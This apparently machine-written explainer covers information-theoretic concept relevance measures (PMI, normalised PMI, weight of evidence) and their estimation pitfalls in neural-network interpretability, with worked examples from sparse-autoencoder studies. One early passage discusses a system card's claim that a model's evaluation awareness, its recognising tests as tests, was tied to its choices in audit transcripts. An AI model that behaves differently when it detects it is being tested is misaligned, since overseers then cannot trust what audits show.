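# Information-theoretic measures of concept relevance and their estimation pitfalls

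## What a concept relevance score compares

A concept relevance score measures how closely a property that people can name, such as "mentions a medicine", is associated with something a neural network does. A network's inner state is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers use these scores to help interpret it by linking parts of it, or the network's outputs, to named concepts. Some scores come from information theory, which measures how much knowing about one event reduces uncertainty about another. These include the probability ratio, pointwise mutual information, the weight of evidence and information gain. All four use the same few counts but combine them with different formulas.

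A typical claim is that the concept "mentions a medicine" is relevant to a chatbot's advice to see a doctor. To measure this, a researcher has to decide how to detect that a text mentions a medicine, what counts as advice to see a doctor, which texts to count, and what to compare the result with. Each choice can affect the result. A list of drug names and a trained classifier will pick out different texts. If the chatbot advises seeing a doctor after a quarter of the texts that mention a medicine, that rate is high compared with the rate for all texts, but perhaps very low compared with the rate for other texts about illness.

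A claim from November 2026 involves the same choices. The AI company Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2 connects "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition of a test as a test, with choices the model made in 43% of the transcripts of an automated audit. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines this figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge marks it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readouts link the awareness to something concrete the model did. The detector is therefore an investigator plus a judge with a cut-off at 6, the outcome is a "substantive choice", the inputs are audit transcripts, and the comparison is with earlier Claude models, which scored between 32% and 36%. Cheema objects that there is no estimate of how the awareness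 changed the behaviour, in direction or size. Such an estimate would require comparing behaviour with and without the awareness, which the comparison with older models does not do.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found much the same choices in 19 earlier studies, which differed in the formula for the score, the source of the concept labels, the size of an input (a pixel, a word or a whole document) and the dataset. The paper's list omits the outcome only because the outcome was always the activity of some part of a network.

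### Concepts, units and latents

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "concept" for a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent, such as words that start with "anti-" or the names of capital cities. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a concept more simply, as a set of inputs. Counting requires the simpler definition, so here a concept is a property that a person can name and that each input either has or lacks. The model may or may not represent that property, and researchers often want to find out whether it does.

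A unit is any part of a network that produces one number, its activation, for each input. A single neuron is the simplest unit, but an awkward one, because it often becomes active on several unrelated kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to models storing a vast number of concepts, each spread over a combination of neurons. A direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activations, is also a unit and may fit a concept better.

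Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for such directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. An SAE is a small network that takes the list of activations x at one point in a model and turns it into a longer list a = σ(Wx + b), where the function σ leaves most entries at zero. It then reconstructs x from a as x̂ = Va + c. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c so that x̂ comes close to x while few entries of a are active at once. Each entry of a is called a latent, and the inputs that activate a latent often have something in common that a person can name. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 latents on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model labels a latent by describing what distinguishes ten phrases that activate it from ten that do not.

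The label is therefore a guess from twenty phrases, and the latent may not match it. Sometimes one concept is split among several latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "striped belly", which may become one latent for stripes and another for bellies. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another latent activates instead. These exceptions are hard to notice when looking at the latent alone, but each one causes a text that has the concept to be counted as lacking it.

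Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, can also serve as detectors, and Feldhus and Kopf note negative results in which SAEs did worse than these probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Someone still has to turn each description into a yes or a no before counting.

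### From activations to counts

A latent is usually counted as active when its activation is above zero. Klotz and colleagues use this rule, and Feldhus and Kopf give the same one for neurons. Other cut-offs are common. Oikarinen and colleagues count a unit as active on the inputs in its top fraction α, so with α = 0.05 it is active on the inputs with the highest 5% of activations. This fixes how often the unit counts as active, regardless of the concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses a cut-off based on the mean activation, and in one common SAE design, often only some of the latents had any active inputs under this rule. Concept labels need a rule too. When several people judge an input, Oikarinen and colleagues count the concept as present if at least half of them see it.

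Reducing a unit's activation to a yes or no discards how strongly the unit was active. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, to give lower scores to latents that encode different concepts at different strengths. Oikarinen and colleagues consider it a loss. They tested scores on units whose true function they knew, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation, which uses the full activations, reached 0.88, and the best yes-or-no score reached 0.81. The gap is modest, and the simplest information-theoretic measures require yes-or-no activations.

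The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which the researcher counts concepts and outcomes. It might be the model's own training data or a collection labelled for the purpose, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise keeping it separate from the examples that suggested the explanation. The researcher also has to define a single input. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an SAE normally produces a set of activations for each token. Jiang and colleagues take the highest activation anywhere in a document and convert it to a yes or no for the whole document. A latent that is active on one token in a 1,000-token document therefore counts as present in the document under their method, but as absent from 99.9% of the inputs if each token is counted separately.

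The size of an input affects which concepts turn up. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. In one test chat, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were related to digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the SAE trained on averages was related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

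When the concept and the outcome are both binary, every input falls into one of four cells: concept with outcome, concept without outcome, outcome without concept, or neither. All the probabilities that follow are computed from this two-by-two table. The conditional probability P(Y|c), read "the probability of Y given c", is the share of inputs with outcome Y among those that have concept c. Swapping Y and c gives a different quantity, P(c|Y), as a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. The example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three.

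| Concept | P(concept given active) | P(active given concept) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the right description, but "animal" scores just as well in the middle column, and "dog" scores just as well in the right-hand column. The standard names for the two quantities, precision and recall, do not help much because they swap depending on whether one predicts the unit from the concept or the concept from the unit, and published work does both.

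### Three questions behind one word

"Relevance" can mean that a unit responds to a concept, that an output depends on it, or that two concepts occur together in a dataset. A researcher can fill in a two-by-two table for any of these, so the three meanings are easy to confuse.

A unit's effect on a model's output can't always be inferred from the inputs that activate it, or the reverse. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature, the common name for a unit that people take to stand for a concept. This feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether sentences written to fit a feature's description activated the feature, and whether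 a judge could match the description to text that the model wrote with the feature turned up. Descriptions drawn from activating inputs generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test than descriptions drawn from the tokens a feature promotes, often by wide margins.

An output depends on a unit if changing the unit changes the output, so testing for dependence requires an intervention. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example. When a model is asked for the colour of grass, it answers "Green", and two features for green are active on the same token of the question. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature is for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and when the question asks for the code for green, suppressing it changes the answer to the code for blue. The two features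 could be active on the word "green" equally often, so activation frequency alone might not distinguish them. Anthropic then took ten groups of similar features and asked another model to identify the feature that mattered. Given the texts that most activate each feature, the model scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. This is close to guessing, though the test was small and the features' similarity made it hard.

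An older use of "relevance" concerns dependence on the output side. In layer-wise relevance propagation, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains it, credit for an output passes backwards through the network, and each part receives a share. The share measures how much that part contributed, but doesn't identify which concept it encodes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise gives each concept a relevance score for a particular output. These attributions can differ from a ratio of probabilities over a dataset, even when both have the same name.

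Concepts can occur together in a dataset whether or not any model has learned to associate them. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of Tulu-3's training examples and found that mathematics, lists and typeset formulas in the prompts went with "hope" in the responses, because the answers to mathematics problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". This finding described only the training data. When they gave Tulu-3 new prompts, they found that the model had learned to use the phrase, and that a problem in several parts with a character in it could trigger the phrase even in some programming questions.

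Counts can also mislead about what a unit responds to. A latent may match "striped belly" because it responds to the background where striped birds tend to appear. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matched latents changed as they should. Larger SAEs matched the human labels better in the counts but tended to do worse on the altered images. Searching through more latents turns up more good matches, some of which are presumably accidental.

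### The running example

Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot 10,000 documents, one at a time, and 1,000 of the replies advise seeing a doctor. That advice is the outcome Y. Concept A is that the document mentions a medicine, concept B that it mentions an antidote, and concept C that it mentions snake venom.

| Concept A | Y | not Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| absent | 500 | 7,500 | 8,000 |
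| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

| Concept B | Y | not Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| absent | 992 | 8,998 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

| Concept C | Y | not Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| absent | 999 | 9,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The bottom row is the same in all three tables because the outcome does not change with the concept under study. Half of the replies with the advice followed a document that mentions a medicine, so P(A|Y) is 0.5. Of the 2,000 documents that mention a medicine, 500 were followed by the advice, so P(Y|A) is 0.25. The tables record only how often the concept and the outcome occurred together. To learn whether the advice depends on the medicine, the researcher would have to delete the medicine from those 500 documents and run the chatbot again. If Y were redefined as "this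 latent is active", the arithmetic would be the same, but the claim would be about the latent instead of the advice.

The measures rank A, B and C differently, but most of them use logarithms. In base 2, the unit is the bit. Doubling a probability adds one bit, halving it subtracts one bit, and leaving it unchanged adds zero. The surprise of an event with probability p is also measured in bits, as −log₂ p. This is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, about 3.32 bits for Y, which has probability 0.1, and about 0.15 bits for the absence of Y, which has probability 0.9.

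Entropy is the average surprise, with each possibility weighted by how often it happens. For Y it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per document. The entropy of a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits, when the answer is always the same, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. Y's entropy measures the total uncertainty about the advice before anyone opens a document, so knowledge of any concept can remove at most 0.47 bits on average.

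## Probability ratios and pointwise mutual information

The probability ratio divides the rate of the outcome among inputs that have the concept by its rate among all inputs:

ratio = P(Y|c) / P(Y)

The chatbot advises seeing a doctor after 10% of all documents but after 25% of those that mention a medicine, so concept A has a ratio of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Antidotes (B) have a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and snake venom (C) has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10. A ratio of 1 means that the concept and the outcome are independent, so knowing whether one occurs does not change the probability of the other. A ratio below 1 means that they occur together less often than if they were independent. For example, the 8,000 documents without a medicine have a ratio of 0.0625/0.1 = 0.625.

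The ratio is the same in both directions. Write P(c,Y) for the share of inputs that have both the concept and the outcome. Then P(Y|c) = P(c,Y)/P(c) and P(c|Y) = P(c,Y)/P(Y), so

P(Y|c) / P(Y) = P(c,Y) / (P(c) P(Y)) = P(c|Y) / P(c)

The middle expression does not change when c and Y swap places. For concept A, the right-hand side is 0.5/0.2, which is also 2.5. The two conditional probabilities can be far apart, as they are for B (0.8 and 0.008), but dividing each by its own base rate gives the same ratio. A ratio of 8 therefore doesn't show whether most antidote documents lead to the advice or most of the advice follows antidote documents.

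The middle expression also compares the observed count with the count expected by chance. If medicines and the advice were independent, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200 documents would have both, but the table has 500. For B, the expected count is 1 and the observed count is 8. For C, the expected count is 0.1 and the observed count is 1.

### The logarithm and its ceiling

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio. It is 1.32 bits for A, 3.00 for B and 3.32 for C. Independence gives a PMI of 0, and a ratio below 1 gives a negative PMI, such as −0.68 bits for the absence of a medicine.

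PMI is also the reduction in an outcome's surprise from learning that a concept is present. Before the reader opens a document, the advice has a surprise of 3.32 bits. Once the reader knows that the document mentions a medicine, the probability of the advice rises to 0.25 and its surprise falls to 2 bits, a reduction of 1.32 bits. Snake venom removes all 3.32 bits, because the only document that mentions it led to the advice.

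The share of inputs with both the concept c and the event Y can't exceed the share with either one, so P(c,Y) is at most P(c) and at most P(Y). The ratio P(c,Y)/(P(c)P(Y)) is therefore at most 1/P(Y) and at most 1/P(c). In bits, PMI can't exceed −log₂ P(Y) or −log₂ P(c), and the more common event sets the stricter limit, so a concept more common than Y can't remove all −log₂ P(Y) bits of surprise about Y.

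A's concept appears in 2,000 documents, but the chatbot gave the advice only 1,000 times, so at most half of the medicine documents could have led to it. That caps A's ratio at 5 and its PMI at 2.32 bits. A therefore cannot reach B's score of 3.00, however closely medicines and the advice go together. For B and C, the advice is more common than the concept, so the cap is 3.32 bits, which C reaches with a single document. PMI has no lower limit, and it is minus infinity if a concept and an outcome never occur together.

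### From Fano to word associations

The information theorist Robert Fano defined this quantity in 1961 under the name "mutual information", which now usually means its average over all the cells of the table. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) made it a standard tool for studying language. Psychologists had measured which words people associate by asking a few thousand subjects to respond to 200 words. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words in news-agency text, and compared that with the frequency expected by chance. Their "association ratio" is therefore not quite symmetric. In 44 million words from 1988, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times.

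In 15 million words from 1987, "doctors" and "dentists" scored 11.3 bits after occurring together only 8 times, while "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 after occurring together 30 times. The first pair scored higher because "dentists" was rarer than "nurses". "Doctor" followed by "with" scored 0.96. As a very rough rule, Church and Hanks found that pairs above 3 bits tended to be interesting. They left out pairs seen five times or fewer because the score is unstable when counts are very small.

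The threshold of 3 bits does not carry over to the chatbot. Two words as rare in news text as "doctors" and "nurses" can score more than 13 bits, but no concept can score above 3.32 bits with an outcome as common as the advice. A concept that exactly predicts a very common outcome may therefore score lower than two rare words that are only loosely associated.

Negative scores are hard to establish for rare events. Two words that each appear ten times per million words would occur together by chance with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and Church and Hanks could not easily observe a probability below about 10⁻⁷. In the running example, chance predicts 0.1 documents with both snake venom and the advice, so finding none would have been no evidence that venom discourages the advice. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (Mohammad and Hirst, 2012) describes the common response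 of setting all negative scores to zero.

### Why rare events score higher

PMI tends to be higher for rare events, and part of this effect remains even when the counts are exact. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (Williams, 2022) isolates this part by holding the odds ratio fixed. This ratio is the odds of the outcome with the concept divided by its odds without the concept, and it does not depend on how common either event is. With an odds ratio of 16, PMI is 0.68 bits when both events have a probability of 0.5, 2.29 bits when both have a probability of 0.1, and 3.96 bits when both have a probability of 0.001.

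Williams also works through old smallpox data from Sheffield. About half of the unvaccinated patients died, against 5% of the vaccinated. Only 12% of the patients were unvaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying is 2.30 bits. Williams then reweights the table so that half of the patients are unvaccinated, without changing either group's death rate. The vaccine protects just as well, but PMI drops to 0.87 bits because it compares the death rate among the unvaccinated with the overall death rate, which has risen from 10% to 27%.

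Favouring rare events can still be justified. Williams takes the phrase "suspicious coincidence" from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who compared the cortex to a detective and argued in 1985 that a coincidence is suspicious only if the events are rare. Drug regulators use the ratio, which they call the "relative reporting ratio", to compare how often a reaction occurs with a particular drug to how often it occurs overall. The ratio can reach higher values for reactions that are rare overall, which suits a search for unusual side effects.

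For other purposes, researchers try to weaken the preference. Mohammad and Hirst give a general form of one correction, which multiplies PMI by n/(n + 1), where n is the count of the rarer event. This barely changes A, where n is 1,000. It lowers B from 3.00 to 2.73 and halves C to 1.66, so B moves to first place and C falls to second. The correction discounts small counts, but the formula doesn't justify the size of the discount.

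### Normalised PMI

Normalised PMI (NPMI), which the linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009, divides PMI by the surprise of seeing the concept and the outcome together:

NPMI = PMI / −log₂ P(c,Y)

NPMI lies between −1 and 1. If the concept and the outcome only occur together, P(c), P(Y) and P(c,Y) are all equal, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal and NPMI is 1. If the concept and the outcome are independent, NPMI is 0. It approaches −1 as their joint probability approaches 0.

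| Concept | PMI (bits) | Surprise of concept and outcome together (bits) | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (medicine) | 1.32 | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| B (antidote) | 3.00 | 10.29 | 0.29 |
| C (snake venom) | 3.32 | 13.29 | 0.25 |

NPMI reverses the order and ranks A above B. B's PMI is more than twice A's, but its divisor is larger by an even greater factor, because only 8 documents have both an antidote and the advice. The divisor is the PMI that the pair would have if those 8 documents were the only ones with an antidote and the only ones with the advice. The first condition nearly holds, since only two other documents have an antidote, but the second is far from true, because the chatbot gave the advice after 992 documents without one. NPMI penalizes B for the advice given without an antidote, whereas PMI does not. If 1,000 documents mentioned an antidote and 800 of them led to the advice, B's PMI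 would still be 3.00 bits, but its NPMI would be 0.82.

### Is either order right?

PMI's ranking is better for predicting whether the chatbot will advise seeing a doctor after a given document about an antidote. The chatbot does so after 80% of such documents, and their rarity doesn't affect that prediction. NPMI is more useful for finding a short description of when the chatbot gives the advice, because "documents about antidotes" would miss 99% of the cases.

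The second use works well in an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, where the unit is active on two dogs and a cat out of six pictures. The probability ratio is 1 for "animal", which correctly rules it out, but 2 for both "dog" and "pet". NPMI separates these two concepts, with a score of 0.63 for "dog", which doesn't apply to the cat, and 1 for "pet".

In the running example, NPMI separates A and B much less convincingly. If one more of the ten antidote documents had led to the advice, B's NPMI would have been 0.313 against A's 0.306, and B would have ranked first. C's NPMI is low because one document is a tiny part of the 1,000 with the advice, not because NPMI corrects for a concept being seen only once. Two concepts that each appear in only one document have an NPMI of 1 if it is the same document.

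An alternative to the ratio is the difference P(Y|c) − P(Y), which is 0.15 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.90 for C. The ratio ranks them in the same order. The two scores always agree on order when the outcome is the same, because P(Y) is then fixed and both increase with P(Y|c). They can disagree when the outcomes differ. Suppose the chatbot recommends an ambulance after 10 of the 10,000 documents, and 8 of those 10 mention a medicine. The ratio for medicines and ambulances is 0.004/0.001 = 4, higher than the 2.5 for seeing a doctor, but the difference is only 0.003, compared with 0.15. A reader who sees "four times likelier" without the base rate could easily mistake the ambulance finding for the larger effect.

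A second difference, P(c,Y) − P(c)P(Y), takes the prevalence of the concept into account. Williams notes that several classical measures of association start from it. Multiplied by the number of documents, it gives the number of joint occurrences beyond what chance predicts, which is 300 for A, 7 for B and 0.9 for C. This puts A far ahead of B, whereas NPMI put it only just ahead. For finding the concept that goes with the most advice, these counts are easier to interpret than the scores in bits. They would be a poor guide for finding rare but strong triggers.

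### A log ratio as a stand-in for a concept

Interpretability researchers have also used a ratio of this kind to detect concepts in the first place. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer and wanted to test whether particular latents matched particular kinds of text. They chose Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. To label millions of tokens automatically, they scored each string of text s by

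log( P(s|context) / P(s) )

This has the form of a PMI between a string and a kind of text. A positive score means the string is more likely in that kind of text than in the dataset as a whole.

Nobody can count how often every possible string occurs, so Bricken and colleagues used simple models for both terms of the ratio. For P(s), they multiplied the frequencies of the tokens in the string, as if tokens occurred independently. For the other term, they gave each of the four DNA letters a probability of 1/4. For base64, each of the 64 allowed characters got a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰. Because a latent may respond to the text leading up to a token, they computed the score over stretches of different lengths ending at that token and kept the highest.

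For Arabic, they used the symmetry between the two events to estimate P(Arabic|s)/P(Arabic) instead. P(Arabic|s) is 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise, so the score is close to a yes-or-no detector. If P(Arabic) equals Arabic script's share of the training tokens, 0.13%, every wholly Arabic string scores about 9.6 bits, the maximum PMI for that probability.

With this detector, Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. Dividing 81% by the base rate of 0.13% gives a probability ratio of about 620, or 9.3 bits. The share fell from 98% when the latent was strongly active to 25% when it was barely active. Even 25% corresponds to a PMI of 7.6 bits, although the detector put three quarters of those tokens outside Arabic script. An explanation based on a rare concept can therefore have a very high PMI and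 still be wrong for most tokens.

The paper also reports the correlation between each latent's activation and its score: 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. Some of the disagreement came from the scores. The base64 score also picked out hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent, and the DNA score failed on sequences with spaces in them, although the DNA latent activated on them. Other disagreements came from the latents. The Arabic latent did not activate on the prefix for "the", where a different latent was active.

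Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse. Most of the latents they found, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no simple formula for P(s|context), and they assess those in other ways. The method works for concepts that a list of characters can define, but nearly all the concepts that matter for claims about a model's behaviour can't be defined that way.

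### Searching for unexpected pairs

Jiang and colleagues use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as concept detectors, so they do not have to write a formula for each concept. They compute NPMI for pairs of latents to find concepts that unexpectedly occur together. Both events in the ratio are now concepts, and the score describes the documents.

The main difficulty is the number of pairs, almost 1.9 billion from 61,521 labelled latents. Many of the strongest pairs are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep pairs with a high NPMI whose labels have dissimilar meanings, according to a separate language model. They also drop labels about syntax, and can remove pairs that are active mostly on the same or neighbouring tokens, since the two latents often represent one badly labelled concept.

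Jiang and colleagues also considered conditional occurrence, the larger of P(i|j) and P(j|i) for latents i and j. In the running example it is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. It is easier to interpret than NPMI and can capture a one-way pattern, for example that most text about a certain race is offensive. But it doesn't control for how common each concept is. If 90% of documents were in English, any concept unrelated to language would have a conditional occurrence of at least 0.9 with English, and an NPMI of 0. In a sample of a million pairs, more had a high conditional occurrence than a high NPMI. This made it harder to choose a cut-off for conditional occurrence, so they mainly used NPMI.

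That reason is practical, but NPMI has a drawback, which shows in a set of online comments for which they report both scores. Informal language and personal opinions or anecdotes have a conditional occurrence of 0.86 and an NPMI of 0.83. Profanity and strong disapproval have a conditional occurrence of 0.90, but an NPMI of only 0.41. About 90% of the comments with profanity express strong disapproval, while only 8% of those with strong disapproval contain profanity. NPMI ranks this one-way pattern much lower, just as it ranks antidotes below medicines. If nearly every comment about a small group is offensive, but most offensive comments are about something else, the pair will have a modest NPMI, and a search for bias against the group could miss it.

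#### Tests with planted correlations

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues planted correlations in ordinary text. They had a language model write sets of ten texts, each set with an odd combination of properties, and mixed each set with 990 texts from the Pile, a large public training dataset. One set was in Croatian with many emojis, and another discussed the rules of baseball in slang. A third gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone, which planted two correlations, one between economics and academic tone and one between economics and conservatism. The search recovered all the planted correlations.

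NPMI suits this task because it does not give a pair a low score merely for being rare. Two latents that are active on exactly the ten planted texts have an NPMI of 1. If one of them is also active on ten other texts, the score is still 0.85. The test was easier because the planted properties were unusual in the rest of the corpus. A property that is already common, such as emojis in a collection of chat messages, would be harder to find.

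For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the texts to a language model and asked it for up to ten correlations between clearly different properties. Its answers changed when they shuffled the texts, and it found the planted correlations only some of the time.

They repeated the test with 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted. The search kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 and a label similarity below 0.2, and it again recovered the planted correlations. The share of relevant pairs among those it kept grew with the number of planted texts. The language model read the same corpus in ten batches of 1,000, and its success depended heavily on the subject:

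| Planted correlation | Batches in which the language model found it, 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The marking was somewhat lenient, because it counted a pair as relevant if the labels contained certain keywords, and a latent labelled "Russian" or "Slavic" could count as Croatian. Someone who didn't already know what to look for would have had to recognise the pattern from such labels and the texts behind them.

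#### Findings in real data

Nobody knows the correct answers for real data, so Jiang and colleagues checked the detectors instead. They took 5,000 online comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile, and kept pairs of latents with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. For each pair, they wrote a new label for each latent independently of the other, asked a language model which texts in a subset had each property, and recomputed NPMI from its answers. These pairs generally still scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model or taken from a topic model, an older method that groups words that occur together. Random pairs of latents mostly scored low. One pair the language model had proposed, criticism of media bias and talk of Russian interference in elections, never occurred together in the sample.

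The relabelling guards against latents with wrong labels, but not against mistakes by the judging language model, which could affect both properties in a pair.

In the online comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion, and a language model confirmed most of the broader correlations these pairs suggested. Jiang and colleagues treat this as evidence of bias in the dataset. The score reflects only whether both concepts appear in the same comment, so a comment that insults a religious group could count the same as one that quotes the insult to object to it.

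In the Pile, questions and answers tended to appear with software, and biographies with lists of categories. Reading the texts showed that the first pairing came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia articles. Both sites are major sources for the Pile, so the pairings found by the search reflect how the dataset was put together.

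Jiang and colleagues also used this search to find the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data, by pairing latents from the prompts with latents from the responses. The language model they used for comparison missed it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the training examples, and it is unclear whether anyone meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

Jiang and colleagues could not determine from NPMI which property of a prompt triggers the phrase, because mathematics, lists and typeset formulas tend to occur together. They identified it by varying five candidate properties in new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model as Tulu-3, never used the phrase.

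## Weight of evidence

PMI compares how often a concept appears in inputs with the outcome and in all inputs, a group that includes the ones with the outcome. The weight of evidence compares the inputs with the outcome to the inputs without it:

weight of evidence = log₂ ( P(c|Y) / P(c|not Y) )

Of the documents that led the chatbot to advise seeing a doctor, half mention a medicine, compared with one in six (1,500) of the other 9,000. The ratio of these proportions is 3, so the weight of evidence for concept A is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

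An equivalent definition uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of the advice are 1 to 9 over all documents and 500 to 1,500, or 1 to 3, over those that mention a medicine. The medicine triples the odds, which again gives 1.58 bits. The definitions agree because of Bayes' rule, by which P(Y|c) = P(c|Y)P(Y)/P(c) and P(not Y|c) = P(c|not Y)P(not Y)/P(c). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(c):

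P(Y|c) / P(not Y|c) = P(Y) / P(not Y) × P(c|Y) / P(c|not Y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

The prior log-odds apply before the reader knows about the concept, and the posterior log-odds apply afterwards. For medicines, the sum is −3.170 + 1.585 = −1.585.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about this logarithm in 1878, and Alan Turing used it in codebreaking during the Second World War. Turing's colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, promoted it for decades. His *Weight of Evidence* (1985) calls the topic almost as important as probability. He preferred the word "evidence" to "information" because the quantity was in use long before Claude Shannon founded information theory.

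The weight of evidence is also the difference between two PMIs. PMI(c;Y) is log₂ P(c|Y)/P(c) and PMI(c;not Y) is log₂ P(c|not Y)/P(c), so P(c) cancels when one subtracts the second from the first:

weight of evidence = PMI(c;Y) − PMI(c;not Y)

| Concept | PMI with the advice | PMI with no advice | Weight of evidence (bits) | Odds of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (medicine) | 1.32 | −0.26 | 1.58 | 1 to 3 |
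| B (antidote) | 3.00 | −2.17 | 5.17 | 4 to 1 |
| C (snake venom) | 3.32 | minus infinity | infinite | 1 to 0 |

An antidote raises the probability of the advice from 10% to 80%, which accounts for 3.00 bits. It also lowers the probability of no advice from 90% to 20%, which accounts for the other 2.17 bits. For any single outcome, including this one, weight of evidence ranks concepts in the same order as PMI. The spacing differs because weight of evidence, unlike PMI, has no upper limit.

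Evidence of infinite weight makes a possible outcome certain, however unlikely it was before. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, defend infinite scores because they consider any rise to certainty extremely significant, however small. That is reasonable when the probabilities are known exactly, but C's score depends on one document. If just one of the 9,000 documents without the advice had also mentioned snake venom, C's weight of evidence would be 3.17 bits, well below B's. Smoothing, which adds imaginary counts, removes the infinity, but the score then depends on how many counts the researcher adds.

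### Base rates and chosen alternatives

The identity keeps the base rate in a separate term, so the weight of evidence does not depend on the share of inputs in a dataset that have the outcome. Suppose the researcher balances the dataset by keeping all 1,000 documents that led to the advice and a random 1,000 of the others. Medicines still appear in half of the first group and about a sixth of the second, so their weight of evidence is still 1.58 bits. Their PMI falls from 1.32 to 0.58 bits because the base rate has risen to 50%. Two researchers who study the same chatbot with differently balanced datasets can therefore compare weights of evidence, but not PMIs.

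The weight of evidence depends on how common the concept is. Reweighting the Sheffield smallpox data so that half of the patients are unvaccinated lowers the weight of evidence from about 3.1 bits to 1.4, and it also lowers PMI.

Reporting the terms separately can make a prediction easier to follow, because a single posterior probability hides how much each term counts for or against the label. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tumour that a classifier labels malignant. The prior log-odds and the cells' radius and area all count slightly against that label, while the cells' concavity and compactness count very strongly for it.

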